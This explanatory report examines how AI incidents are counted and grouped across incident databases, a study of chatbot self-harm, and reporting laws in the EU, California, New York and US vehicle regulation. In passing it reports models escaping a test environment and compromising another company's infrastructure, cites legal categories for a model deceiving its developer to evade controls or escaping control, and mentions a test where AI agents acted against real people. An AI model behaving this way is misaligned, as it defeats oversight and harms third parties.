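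Such data can serve as a record of news coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's contents into fourteen themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Late articles probably shift these shares by creating extra entries more often in some themes than in others, because a death that leads to a lawsuit stays in the news much longer than a chatbot's embarrassing mistake.

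### A 45-day window for finding duplicates

Allmendinger and colleagues wanted a single list of incidents from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Adding the three totals would have counted many incidents two or three times, so they wrote a procedure for matching records that describe the same incident.

The software first groups records that share an article's web address or an AI Incident Database number, whatever their dates. A language model then reads the summary of each OECD event that neither of the other collections covers, and keeps the event only if harm occurred and an AI system was part of the cause. This removes hazards, along with ordinary malware and IT failures.

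The software next looks for records that might describe the same incident. Two records become candidates if their dates are within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries have a similarity score of at least 0.2. The score runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. A word has more weight if it appears often in the record and less if it appears in many other records. "Pharmacy" would therefore count for more than "chatbot" if most records in the collection mentioned chatbots.

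Suppose one record about the pharmacy has the weights pharmacy 2, dose 2 and chatbot 1, and another has pharmacy 2, repair 2 and chatbot 1. The software multiplies the two weights of each shared word and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. It then divides this sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Both lengths are 3, so the score is 5/9, or 0.56, which is high enough to make the records candidates. A record about a school chatbot, with the weights school 2, lawsuit 2 and chatbot 1, shares only "chatbot" with the first record. Their score is 1/9, or 0.11, so the software would not treat them as candidates.

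Unlike the OECD's embeddings, this score depends on the words themselves. If one article says "overdoses" and another says "poisonings", the similar meaning does not raise their score. The low threshold of 0.2 helps to compensate, because records need only a few distinctive words in common to go on to the next step.

There, a language model receives the titles, dates and summaries of the candidates and groups them into incidents. It is supposed to join records of a single occurrence or one "continuous episode" in which the system and the actor stay the same, and to add any lawsuit or recall that followed. It should keep apart separate occurrences of the same kind, round-up articles, and similar harms by different actors. If two robotaxis hit cyclists in the same week, for example, the crashes would count as two incidents, however similar the stories.

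The 45-day window determines only which records the model compares. It is not a gap threshold, and the model's instructions set no maximum pause within an episode. A time limit makes sense as a way to limit the number of comparisons, since the monitor's 14,530 entries alone would make more than 100 million pairs. A wider window would change the total only if the model classified some of the extra candidates as the same incident. In the murder classifications, by contrast, a longer τ merges killings automatically.

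The 45-day window can separate records of the same incident, because databases date incidents differently. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC generally give the date of the incident, while the OECD gives the date of a news report. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the record, the recorded date was a median of 117 days later. For a quarter of these incidents, it was at least 485 days later. If one record of an incident uses the date of the first harm and another uses the date of a lawsuit, the two dates can easily be more than 45 days apart.

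A later check is meant to catch some of these. Dividing the records into clusters can split one incident across two clusters. Where this may have happened, a language model compares the two groups again and labels them "same" or "different". It does the same for pairs of records from the two human-edited collections if their similarity score is at least 0.3. The earlier grouping step never merges two such records, which protects editors' decisions to list them separately. The published instructions include no date limit for these checks.

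If the model first answers "same", it judges the pair twice more without seeing that answer, and the majority of the three answers decides. A first answer of "different" is final. This makes wrong merges much rarer than missed ones. If each answer had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the model would merge about 2 per cent of the pairs that should stay separate and fail to merge about 11 per cent of those that belong together.

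Allmendinger and colleagues intended this imbalance. They tell the model to keep records apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". As a result, the total is more likely to be too high than too low, and incidents that stay in the news for a long time are the most likely to appear twice.

The grouping produced the 9,001 incidents mentioned earlier. Of these, 2,872 come from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 6,129, about two-thirds, come from the OECD monitor. When an OECD record matched an incident in either of the other collections, the software added it to that incident, so the 6,129 should be incidents that only the monitor had, plus any whose match the software missed. Allmendinger and colleagues checked their incident labels against a human coder's and found close agreement, but they report no such check of the grouping.

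The procedure would not settle whether the pharmacy's overdoses were one incident or two. If the only two records were dated to the last March overdose and the first April one, they would be 54 days apart, and the procedure would not select them together as candidates. The later check might still compare them. The model would then have to classify the nine overdoses that followed the failed repair as part of a continuous episode or as a separate occurrence of the same kind, and its instructions would support either answer.

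### Counting chatbots and self-harm

Grouping matters a great deal for the study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues, and less when an entry describes one crash or one arrest. Mengesha and colleagues set out to count harmful conversations rather than deaths or news stories, and their counts for 2025 range from 3 to about 4,000,000.

They first searched the AI Incident Database. By default, their software gave a language model only each entry's title, description and named parties. The model judged whether the entry matched the question and estimated the lowest and highest number of harms described. Of the twelve matches for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests in which researchers had drawn out harmful responses, and three were composite narratives. Two of the composite narratives account for nearly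 all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

The lower figure appears to come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, which is based on a single news report. The entry says people have created at least 10,000 chatbots that promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. If the model took its 10,000 from there, only fourteen harms remain for the other eleven entries. The entry's description doesn't say how many of the chatbots promoted self-harm, or whether anyone in the United States used them. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded harms as a minimum for the true number. That works for a list of deaths, but a count of chatbots doesn't establish a minimum number of harmful conversations.

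The other large entry is apparently the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, which covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence each week. That weekly figure is higher than the top of the range for the whole year. The two figures also measure different things, because a user can show signs of suicidal thoughts and receive a good response. For Mengesha and colleagues' question, all of these users count towards exposure, but only some count towards harm.

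The third composite narrative seems to be the AI Incident Database's *Incident 951*, about the American Psychological Association's warning to regulators that chatbots on Character.AI were posing as licensed therapists. The entry also mentions a 14-year-old in Florida who reportedly died by suicide. If a death like this also has its own entry, anyone who adds up the harms in all the entries counts it twice.

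The OECD monitor gave more matches but fewer cases. Mengesha and colleagues downloaded its US entries on chatbots and generated content that involved death, injury or psychological harm, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed composite narratives and duplicates, three individual cases remained, with four harms between them. For 2024, eight matches fell to one case. They don't say how many of the other 74 entries for 2025 were duplicates and how many were composites, so the drop doesn't measure how often the four-day window splits a story. It does show that a raw total can mislead on a subject that produces many lawsuits and trend articles.

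| Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3 | Individual cases left from the OECD entries, with four harms |
| 12 | Matching entries in the AI Incident Database |
| 77 | Matching OECD entries, including duplicates and composite narratives |
| 10,014–110,025 | A language model's estimate of the harms in the twelve entries |
| About 4 million | Conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, estimated from usage |
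| About 12 million | Conversations in which it could have done so, estimated from usage |

Mengesha and colleagues tested how well a language model recognises matching entries about chatbots. The model agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. However, there were only a few raters, and the reported agreement scores cover whether an entry matched, not how many harms it described.

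### How usage data gives four million

The largest harm figure comes from a series of multiplications. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 18 per cent of them, or about 25 million people, were in the US, and that ChatGPT received roughly three-quarters of the traffic to the main chatbots. Together, these figures imply about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. The same method gives about 243 million by December 2025.

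OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15 per cent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this rate to all US chatbot users gives about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 at the end of 2025. The monthly figures add up to about 4 million conversations for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

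These figures count users per week rather than conversations, because OpenAI reports a share of the users active in a week. Someone who has five such conversations in one week counts once, while someone whose conversation continues for ten weeks can count ten times. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The estimate avoids having to decide where an incident ends, but it still relies on a seven-day window.

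To estimate harm from exposure, they assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. These rates, which come from OpenAI's tests of successive models, are the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI chose test conversations that were especially likely to produce bad responses, and says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also graded responses on several safety conditions, so a response could fail without encouraging self-harm.

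The true number of harmful conversations in 2025 could therefore be well below 4 million. Other errors may make the estimate too low. The 0.15 per cent figure leaves out users who only hinted at suicidal thoughts, and companies whose chatbots are designed to agree with users may have had higher failure rates than OpenAI. But using a failure rate from deliberately difficult cases probably raises the estimate by more than these errors lower it.

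### Why divide harm by exposure

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a count of incidents can rise for at least three reasons: people become more likely to report harm, more people use the systems, or the systems cause harm more often per use. Only the third means that the systems have become more dangerous. To isolate it, they divide harm by exposure, which gives the fall described earlier, from about 60 per cent of conversations to a third.

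The division also removes some of the error in the failure rates. If chatbots failed in ordinary conversations only a tenth as often as in OpenAI's tests, there would be about 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The share of conversations that were harmful would fall from 6 per cent to about 3.3 per cent, the same proportional fall as before. Mengesha and colleagues make the general argument that stable biases cancel out in comparisons between two periods.

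It works only if the tests exaggerate every model's failures to the same extent, and OpenAI's evidence on that is mixed. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the failure rate on the self-harm test fell from 23 to 9 per cent, a drop of about 61 per cent. OpenAI estimates a similar drop in real use, with 65 per cent fewer poor responses on this subject. But when clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found only 52 per cent fewer undesired answers. Mengesha and colleagues use failure rates of 60 per cent and then 8 per cent, a fall of 87 per cent. On the clinicians' figure, harm per conversation would still have fallen in 2025, but by less.

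Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. In 59 per cent of the runs, exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. Both rose in 10 per cent, and the remaining runs, about 32 per cent, showed no clear trend. A fall in harm per conversation is therefore the most likely reading, but it is far from certain.

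The same method gives a firmer answer for self-driving cars, because US companies have to report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars' total distance rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from around 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. Distance rose and the crash rate fell in 91 per cent of the simulation's runs. Crashes are also much easier to tell apart than harmful conversations, but the regulator warns that a single crash can have several reports, either because more than one company files or because a company files again when it learns more, so someone still has to match reports to crashes before working out a rate.

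## What reporting laws treat as one event, and when they combine repeated failures

Editors and software can regroup AI incidents whenever more information arrives, but a company legally required to report has only days to decide whether a new failure is a separate event, part of an old one or too small to report.

These laws contain two kinds of time limit. A reporting deadline is how long a company has to notify the authority after it learns of an event. An event window determines which failures belong to the same event. Under a fifteen-day deadline, two injuries ten days apart are two events unless some other rule joins them. A rule that adds up losses over six months can combine two failures into one event. AI laws so far rely mostly on deadlines, and the clearest event windows are in EU rules on cybersecurity and finance.

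### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that developed them, to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 3(49), as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

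One victim is enough to make an incident serious, because the definition refers to "the death of a person". The Act is less clear about many small harms. Suppose a faulty system underpays 10,000 people by €20 each. The Act has no rule for adding these losses together, but an authority could treat the faulty calculation as one malfunction that led to €200,000 of harm to property, which might well be serious.

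The European Commission (2025) points out in its draft guidance on these reports that the Act never defines the word "incident". According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A misclassification can be a single wrong output, while a drop in accuracy lasts for some time and covers many outputs. The same fault might therefore lead to one report if the provider reports the drop in accuracy, or dozens if it reports each harmful misclassification.

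A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any case, it must report within fifteen days of the day it or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. None of these time limits determines whether a second failure belongs in the same report.

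The Act's closest thing to a rule for combining repeated failures is its definition of "widespread infringement". One form is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that the same operator commits concurrently in at least three member states. The cases must have common features, such as the same unlawful practice. If a lending tool illegally rejects women in Spain, France and Italy in the same month, the cases probably form one widespread infringement, and the two-day limit applies. If it does so in Spain in January, France in May and Italy in September, the answer depends on what "concurrently" means, and the definition gives no number of days. One could argue that the breaches were not concurrent because they occurred months apart, or that they were because the unlawful practice continued throughout.

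A single incident can also produce several reports. Under Article 73, the provider notifies the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) in each member state where the incident occurred. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish the reports that different parts of the EU system receive. Anyone counting Europe's serious incidents would therefore have to match reports of the same incident from different countries.

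### Which parts of Article 73 apply in December 2026

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the European Union adopted a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They leave Article 73 itself unchanged but postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

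On a plain reading, the reporting duty is in force but applies to hardly anyone, because it covers providers of high-risk systems and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply yet. Many systems now on sale may stay outside the Act even after December 2027, because it will cover older systems only if their design changes significantly after the new starting date. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

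The amendments also change who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, instead of to national authorities. The same applies to AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office must then pass the information to the country where the company or its representative is located. A failure that harms people in five countries could therefore produce one report if the company made the model and the system, but five if it built the system on another company's model.

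Machinery will follow a separate timetable. The amendments move it out of the main group of regulated products, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

The final guidance could still settle some counting questions. The European Commission invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 and said it wanted its approach to fit with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in the summer of 2026 that the final version had not appeared, and the Commission doesn't seem to have published one since.

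### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU AI Act describes as models "with systemic risk", must already report serious incidents. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track, document and report relevant information about these incidents "without undue delay". This wording sets no number of days and doesn't specify whether repeated failures need separate reports.

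A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in both. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They also agree to update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report within sixty days after that.

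The code also lets a company include similar serious incidents in its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting timelines. The window for combining incidents therefore depends on which deadline one uses. It lasts between two and fifteen days under the deadline for the first report, but stays open until sixty days after the company has resolved the incident under the deadline for the final report.

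In the pharmacy example, suppose the company behind the assistant's underlying model had signed the code, learned of the overdoses on 2 March, and considered the incident resolved when the pharmacy switched off the dosing feature on 4 March. On the shorter reading, the window for harm to health closes on 17 March, and the nine overdoses in late April need a new report. On the longer reading, the window closes on 3 May, so the company could add all nine to its report on the March overdoses. One could also argue that the second set of overdoses shows the incident was never resolved, in which case the window would still have been open.

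Companies have begun to use these channels. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) describe how OpenAI told the AI Office about models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of another company's infrastructure. They argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

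### Catastrophic incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

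The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. One injury is enough for a loss of control to count, but a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident".

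Because of that phrase, whether the catastrophic threshold is met can depend on where one incident ends. Suppose a model carries out two cyberattacks on hospitals by exploiting the same weakness, and each kills thirty people. The sixty deaths meet the threshold if the attacks count as a single incident, but if they count as two, neither reaches fifty. The law doesn't specify whether a shared cause, a shared attacker or a short interval would make them one incident. The attacks might still be reportable under another heading, for example if the developer had lost control of the model.

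New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, compared with more than two weeks in California. The shorter deadline means the authorities hear about an incident sooner, but it doesn't change how many incidents there are. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as narrower than the EU's, because they apply to only a handful of developers and mostly to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires companies to make their reports public.

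### Crashes of automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses a simpler unit, the crash. Its Standing General Order applies to companies that make or operate automated vehicles and to makers of cars with advanced driver assistance. A crash qualifies only if the automated system was on at impact or at some point in the thirty seconds before it.

The thirty-second window connects the system to the harm. Unlike the windows for murder, it doesn't determine whether one crash should be grouped with another. Without it, a company could avoid reporting a crash if its software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

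Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or needed hospital treatment. The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from a news story. Companies have until the fifteenth of the following month to report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles that cause more than $1,000 of property damage. Each of these crashes needs its own report, even when several are due on the same day.

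If one software fault causes ten minor crashes in May, the company therefore files ten reports in June, even if it already knows about the fault. Separate reports make crash rates easier to measure, because nobody has to split a combined report into individual crashes. But NHTSA then has to work out that the ten crashes have the same cause, which it can do by opening an investigation into a possible defect.

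### Two EU rules that combine small failures

Two EU regulations on digital services add up minor failures until they become reportable, which neither the AI Act nor the US rules do. The cybersecurity regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), covers cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other kinds of digital business. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) covers banks and other financial firms. The EU's legal database listed the financial regulation as in force in April 2026 and the cybersecurity one in July.

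Both set the same three conditions for treating recurring incidents as one reportable event:

- The incidents have occurred at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they pass a threshold that none of them passes alone.

The official reasons for the two rules are almost identical. Repeated failures with the same cause can indicate "significant deficiencies and weaknesses" in how a firm manages risk, even when each failure is minor. The rules therefore treat repetition as evidence about the firm. Criminologists wanted the time between murders to reveal something about the offender, but under these rules the interval only has to be short enough to suggest that the firm hasn't fixed the problem. The shared cause links the failures, as common characteristics linked the killings in the 1998 US definition of serial killings.

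The third condition differs between the two regulations. For digital services, only the firm's own direct financial loss can accumulate. The total must exceed €500,000 or 5 per cent of the firm's annual turnover, whichever is lower. It includes refunds and compensation to customers, lost revenue, overtime, legal advice and repairs, but not fines, insurance premiums or improvements made afterwards.

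Customers' losses therefore count only if the firm pays for them. If a marketplace's pricing software overcharges 100,000 people by €10 each, the marketplace loses €1 million if it refunds everyone, but the overcharges may add nothing to its loss if it refunds nobody.

The rule for recurring incidents doesn't add up other kinds of harm. A cloud provider must report an outage if the service is completely unavailable for more than thirty minutes, but three 25-minute outages with the same cause don't meet that threshold, even though they total 75 minutes. Similarly, an incident that considerably damages one person's health is reportable on its own, but fifty separate incidents that each cause a mild injury count together only if they cost the firm enough money.

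The financial regulation lets more kinds of harm combine. A financial firm's incident is "major" if it affects critical services and either involves a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses, or passes at least two of six other thresholds. The thresholds include:

- more than 10 per cent of the affected service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them;
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in a critical function;
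- effects in two or more member states;
- costs and losses of more than €100,000;
- damage to the firm's reputation, for which coverage in the media is sufficient.

Recurring incidents have to meet this combined test together. Suppose a bank's fraud-detection software blocks legitimate payments three times, for fifty minutes and at a cost of €40,000 each time. No single failure passes the threshold for downtime or cost. The three total 150 minutes and €120,000, which would pass both thresholds and make them one major incident.

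This assumes that firms should add up the downtime, which seems natural but isn't explicit in the regulation. Adding up clients is harder because the same people may be affected each time. If three failures each affect 4 per cent of clients, the total could be 12 per cent, which passes the threshold, or still only 4 per cent, which doesn't.

Financial firms must check for recurring incidents every month, though the very smallest firms and certain other small firms are exempt. A firm that finds a qualifying set reports the incidents in aggregated form, according to Springflod's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), which reproduces the relevant rule. The cybersecurity regulation does not require a monthly check.

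Both regulations also affect where a single incident ends. Under the cybersecurity rules, a complete outage lasts until the service returns to the level it provided before the incident. If a website goes down for twenty minutes, runs very slowly for two and goes down for another twenty, the firm can't count this as two outages, because the service never fully recovered. The boundary depends on the state of the system, so the rule needs no minimum gap. This works well for outages because a firm can measure the level of service, but it would be harder to apply to a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous advice and otherwise works normally.

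### Three failures in five months, or in eight

An invented example shows the effect of the six-month condition. An online marketplace uses an AI system to detect fraudulent sellers. The same fault causes it to suspend honest sellers on 10 January, 25 March and 5 June. Each time, the marketplace spends €200,000 on compensation and repairs. Its annual turnover is €80 million, so the threshold is €500,000, and none of the failures is reportable for any other reason.

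The three failures span 146 days, have the same apparent cause and together cost €600,000. They meet all three conditions, so the marketplace has to report them as one significant incident. The first two together cost €400,000, so the duty to report arises only with the June failure.

Under the regulation, the reporting period starts when the firm is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that a significant incident has occurred. The underlying directive then requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The six-month period determines which failures the report covers, not when it is due. The authority may therefore hear about the January failure five months after it happened, even though the marketplace has met every deadline.

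Suppose the same failures happen on 10 January, 10 May and 5 September. They span 238 days, or nearly eight months, so no six-month period contains all three, and any two in a row cost €400,000. If firms add up only the losses within a six-month period, the marketplace has nothing to report, although it has made the same mistake three times and lost the same amount of money.

The wording could also be read as a test of whether the fault keeps recurring. The regulation requires that the incidents "have occurred at least twice within 6 months", and the January and May failures meet this requirement because they are 120 days apart. The firm would then add up the losses from all the failures, including September's, and the total would again be €600,000.

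The first reading works like the span rule for murder, and the second like the gap rule, under which a group could keep growing for years. The regulation's stated purpose fits either reading. A fault that returns every four months suggests poor risk management at least as strongly as one that returns three times and disappears, but a firm also needs to know when it can stop counting old losses.

The next table assumes that only losses within the same six months count.

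| Cost of each failure | All three in five months | Spread over eight months |
|---|---|---|
| €150,000 | €450,000: no report | €300,000 at most: no report |
| €200,000 | €600,000: report after the third | €400,000 at most: no report |
| €260,000 | €520,000 after two: report after the second | €520,000 after two: report after the second |

For three equal failures, the cut-off changes the outcome only if each costs more than about €167,000 and no more than €250,000. Below that range, even three failures don't reach the threshold, and above it, two are enough. The exact length of the window therefore matters most for moderate failures that recur, which the rule is meant to catch, and less when losses are large or trivial.

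Similarly, if the bank's failures are spread over eight months, any six-month period contains at most two of them, which together cause 100 minutes of downtime and €80,000 in costs. Neither figure passes its threshold, so the bank would have no major incident to report.

### Summary and trend reports for medical devices

EU law on medical devices allows manufacturers to combine incidents that are each serious enough to report. This law matters for AI because software that helps decide on treatment, including the dose of a medicine, can count as a medical device. For such software, the AI Act will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights and leave injuries to the device rules.

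A medical device manufacturer normally reports each serious incident individually. Under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, it may send periodic summary reports instead if the incidents are similar and involve the same device or type of device. The manufacturer must also have identified the root cause or taken corrective action in the field, unless the incidents are common and well documented. A national authority must first agree to the format, content and frequency of the summaries.

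This resembles the AI Incident Database's rule for variants, except that an authority has to approve the arrangement. If the pharmacy's assistant had been a medical device and the company had obtained permission after the March overdoses to file quarterly summaries, the nine overdoses in April might not have appeared until a summary in July, because they involved the same device and a known cause. The authority would then have gone two months without knowing that the repair had failed. It could prevent this by requiring the company to report any incident after a repair individually.

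Article 88 covers incidents that are not serious. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of these incidents, compared with what they expected over a specified period, if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. Manufacturers therefore report the trend, and no single incident has to pass a threshold.

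Suppose a dosing assistant answers 100,000 questions a month and is expected to give two confusing but harmless answers in every 10,000, or 20 a month. If confusing answers arise independently, 35 or more would occur by chance in only about 0.15 per cent of months, so 35 would be a significant increase. But if the number of questions had risen to 175,000, the expected number would be 35, with nothing unusual to report. Mengesha and colleagues make the same adjustment for exposure, and it avoids having to decide which answers belong to one incident.

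It still requires choosing a time period. Suppose the assistant is expected to give 20 confusing answers a month, but gives 35 in one month and 20 in each of the other eleven. The total for the year is 255 instead of the expected 240, and chance alone would produce a total at least that high about one year in six. A manufacturer would find the increase if it checked every month, but would probably miss it if it checked only once a year. The manufacturer proposes the observation period in its own monitoring plan, so authorities have reason to look closely at that choice.

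### How firms can gain by splitting or merging

A firm that wants to avoid reporting benefits from counting failures separately when each is below the reporting threshold. If each is large enough to report on its own, the firm benefits from combining them, because one report attracts less attention than ten and makes its record look better.

A firm can most easily split failures under the two EU rules for recurring incidents by attributing them to different causes. The marketplace could blame its January suspensions on poor training data, the March ones on a badly chosen setting and the June ones on an employee's mistake. All three explanations might be partly true, since most software failures have several contributing causes, and the firm is usually the first to decide which one is the root. The word "apparent" helps because the rule can apply before the firm has proved the cause, so the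 firm can't simply wait for a long investigation to end. But a cause may not become apparent if nobody looks for it.

The financial regulation's binding article requires the "same" apparent root cause, while its explanatory text refers to a "similar" one. The difference is small, but a firm that wanted its failures counted separately would rely on the article.

A firm can also keep its six-month total down by waiting. After failures in January and March that cost €200,000 each, the marketplace could switch the faulty system off until late July, when the January failure is more than six months old. Another €200,000 failure in August would then bring the six-month total to only €400,000. The rule does some good here, because sellers are protected while the system is off. But if the marketplace turns the system back on without fixing it, the rule has only encouraged the marketplace to space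 the failures out.

Firms can't always reduce their reporting by merging failures into one incident, because the merged incident may pass a threshold that the separate failures would not. A bank that treats three one-hour failures over two days as one continuous incident may pass the 24-hour threshold for duration. In California, two attacks with thirty deaths each could pass the catastrophic threshold only if the developer treats them as one.

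Who decides whether to combine failures is probably more important than the length of any time window. The rules on cybersecurity and finance require firms to combine small failures, which reveals problems that would otherwise go unreported. The code of practice for general-purpose models allows firms to combine serious incidents, which reduces the number of reports about problems already known to be serious. This saves paperwork during a burst of nearly identical failures, but it also gives firms a reason to call later failures "similar" and the original incident unresolved. The medical-device rules limit the same temptation by requiring an authority's agreement.

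Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office has five years to use its enforcement powers against an infringement, starting from the day it is committed. For "continuing or repeated infringements", the five years start on the day they cease. A company that broke the same rule every few months would therefore gain nothing under this time limit by arguing that its breaches were repeated rather than continuous.

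## Sorting AI failures by time gap, by cause and by victim

None of the AI databases and laws described so far starts a new incident after a fixed pause, so no official count shows how such a rule would work. Simple probability is enough to work out how it would count repeated failures by one system, and three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 allow a comparison with the alternatives.

### How the count changes as failures become more common

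Suppose an AI system causes *n* independent harm events in a year, at an average rate of λ a day. An editor counts a harm event as a new incident if it happens more than τ days after the previous one.

If the τ days after a harm event are divided into *k* equal slices, each short enough to have a λτ/*k* chance of containing another harm event, the chance that every slice is free of harm is (1 − λτ/*k*)^*k*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches the chance of such a pause, e^(−λτ), where e is about 2.718. If harm occurs once every thirty days on average, the chance of thirty days without any is e^(−1), or 37 per cent.

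There are *n* − 1 gaps between *n* harm events, and each has the same chance of being longer than τ, so on average (*n* − 1)e^(−λτ) of them are. The number of incidents is one more than the number of long gaps, so the expected number of incidents is:

1 + (*n* − 1)e^(−λτ)

The table uses a threshold of thirty days over one year.

| Harm events in the year | Average gap (days) | Chance that a gap exceeds 30 days | Expected incidents |
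|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 183 | 85% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 91 | 72% | 3.2 |
| 12 | 30 | 37% | 5.1 |
| 24 | 15 | 14% | 4.2 |
| 52 | 7 | 1.4% | 1.7 |
| 365 | 1 | Almost zero | 1.0 |

The formula does not require all the gaps to fit inside the year. For exactly twelve harm events in 365 days, the true average is 4.9, not 5.1, but the pattern is the same.

The count rises and then falls because each extra failure has two opposite effects. It adds a gap, which could start a new incident, but it also shortens the other gaps on average. The first effect is stronger while failures are rare. The two balance when *n* = 365/τ + 1, which here is about thirteen failures, or one every 28 days. The peak is therefore close to λ = 1/τ, where the average gap is about as long as the threshold.

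Past the peak, a more harmful system is counted as having fewer incidents. If a company doubles its fleet of robots and failures rise from 24 to 48 a year, the expected number of incidents falls from 4.2 to 1.9. The count is also ambiguous, since 4 failures a year and 33 failures a year both give about three incidents. Under a rule that limits the total span of an incident to thirty days, the count doesn't fall as failures increase. A failure every day gives twelve incidents a year, and further failures don't change that number.

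Changing τ only moves the peak. The intervals between killings had no natural break at which to set τ. The intervals between independent failures don't either, because the chance of a gap longer than τ falls smoothly as τ grows.

Real failures often come in bursts, since a faulty update can reach every user within days. If no gap inside a burst is longer than τ, the burst counts as one incident, and *n* in the formula becomes the number of bursts. Twelve failures in two short bursts give about 1.8 incidents instead of 5.1. But 365 failures in four short bursts give about 3.2 incidents instead of one, because long quiet periods separate the bursts. Bursts lower the count when failures are fairly rare and raise it when they are very common.

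The rule can look absurd when failures recur regularly. If a billing system overcharges customers on the first of every month, a thirty-day threshold groups the year's twelve overcharges into seven incidents, because the gap exceeds thirty days only after a month with thirty-one days.

### Three cases and three ways to sort them

The cases are the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok in the winter of 2025–26, Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped school buses, and a British government test in July 2026 in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The Waymo row covers only Austin, Texas, where the dates are best recorded.

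| Case | By time gap (30 days) | By root cause | By victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | One | One if the cause is the photo-editing feature; one per user if it is the user's request | One per person shown; number unknown |
| Waymo and school buses | Probably two, but possibly one or three | At least two | None injured |
| UK test | One | One if the cause is the test's design; two if it is the model | Several people and organisations |

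### Grok's images of real people

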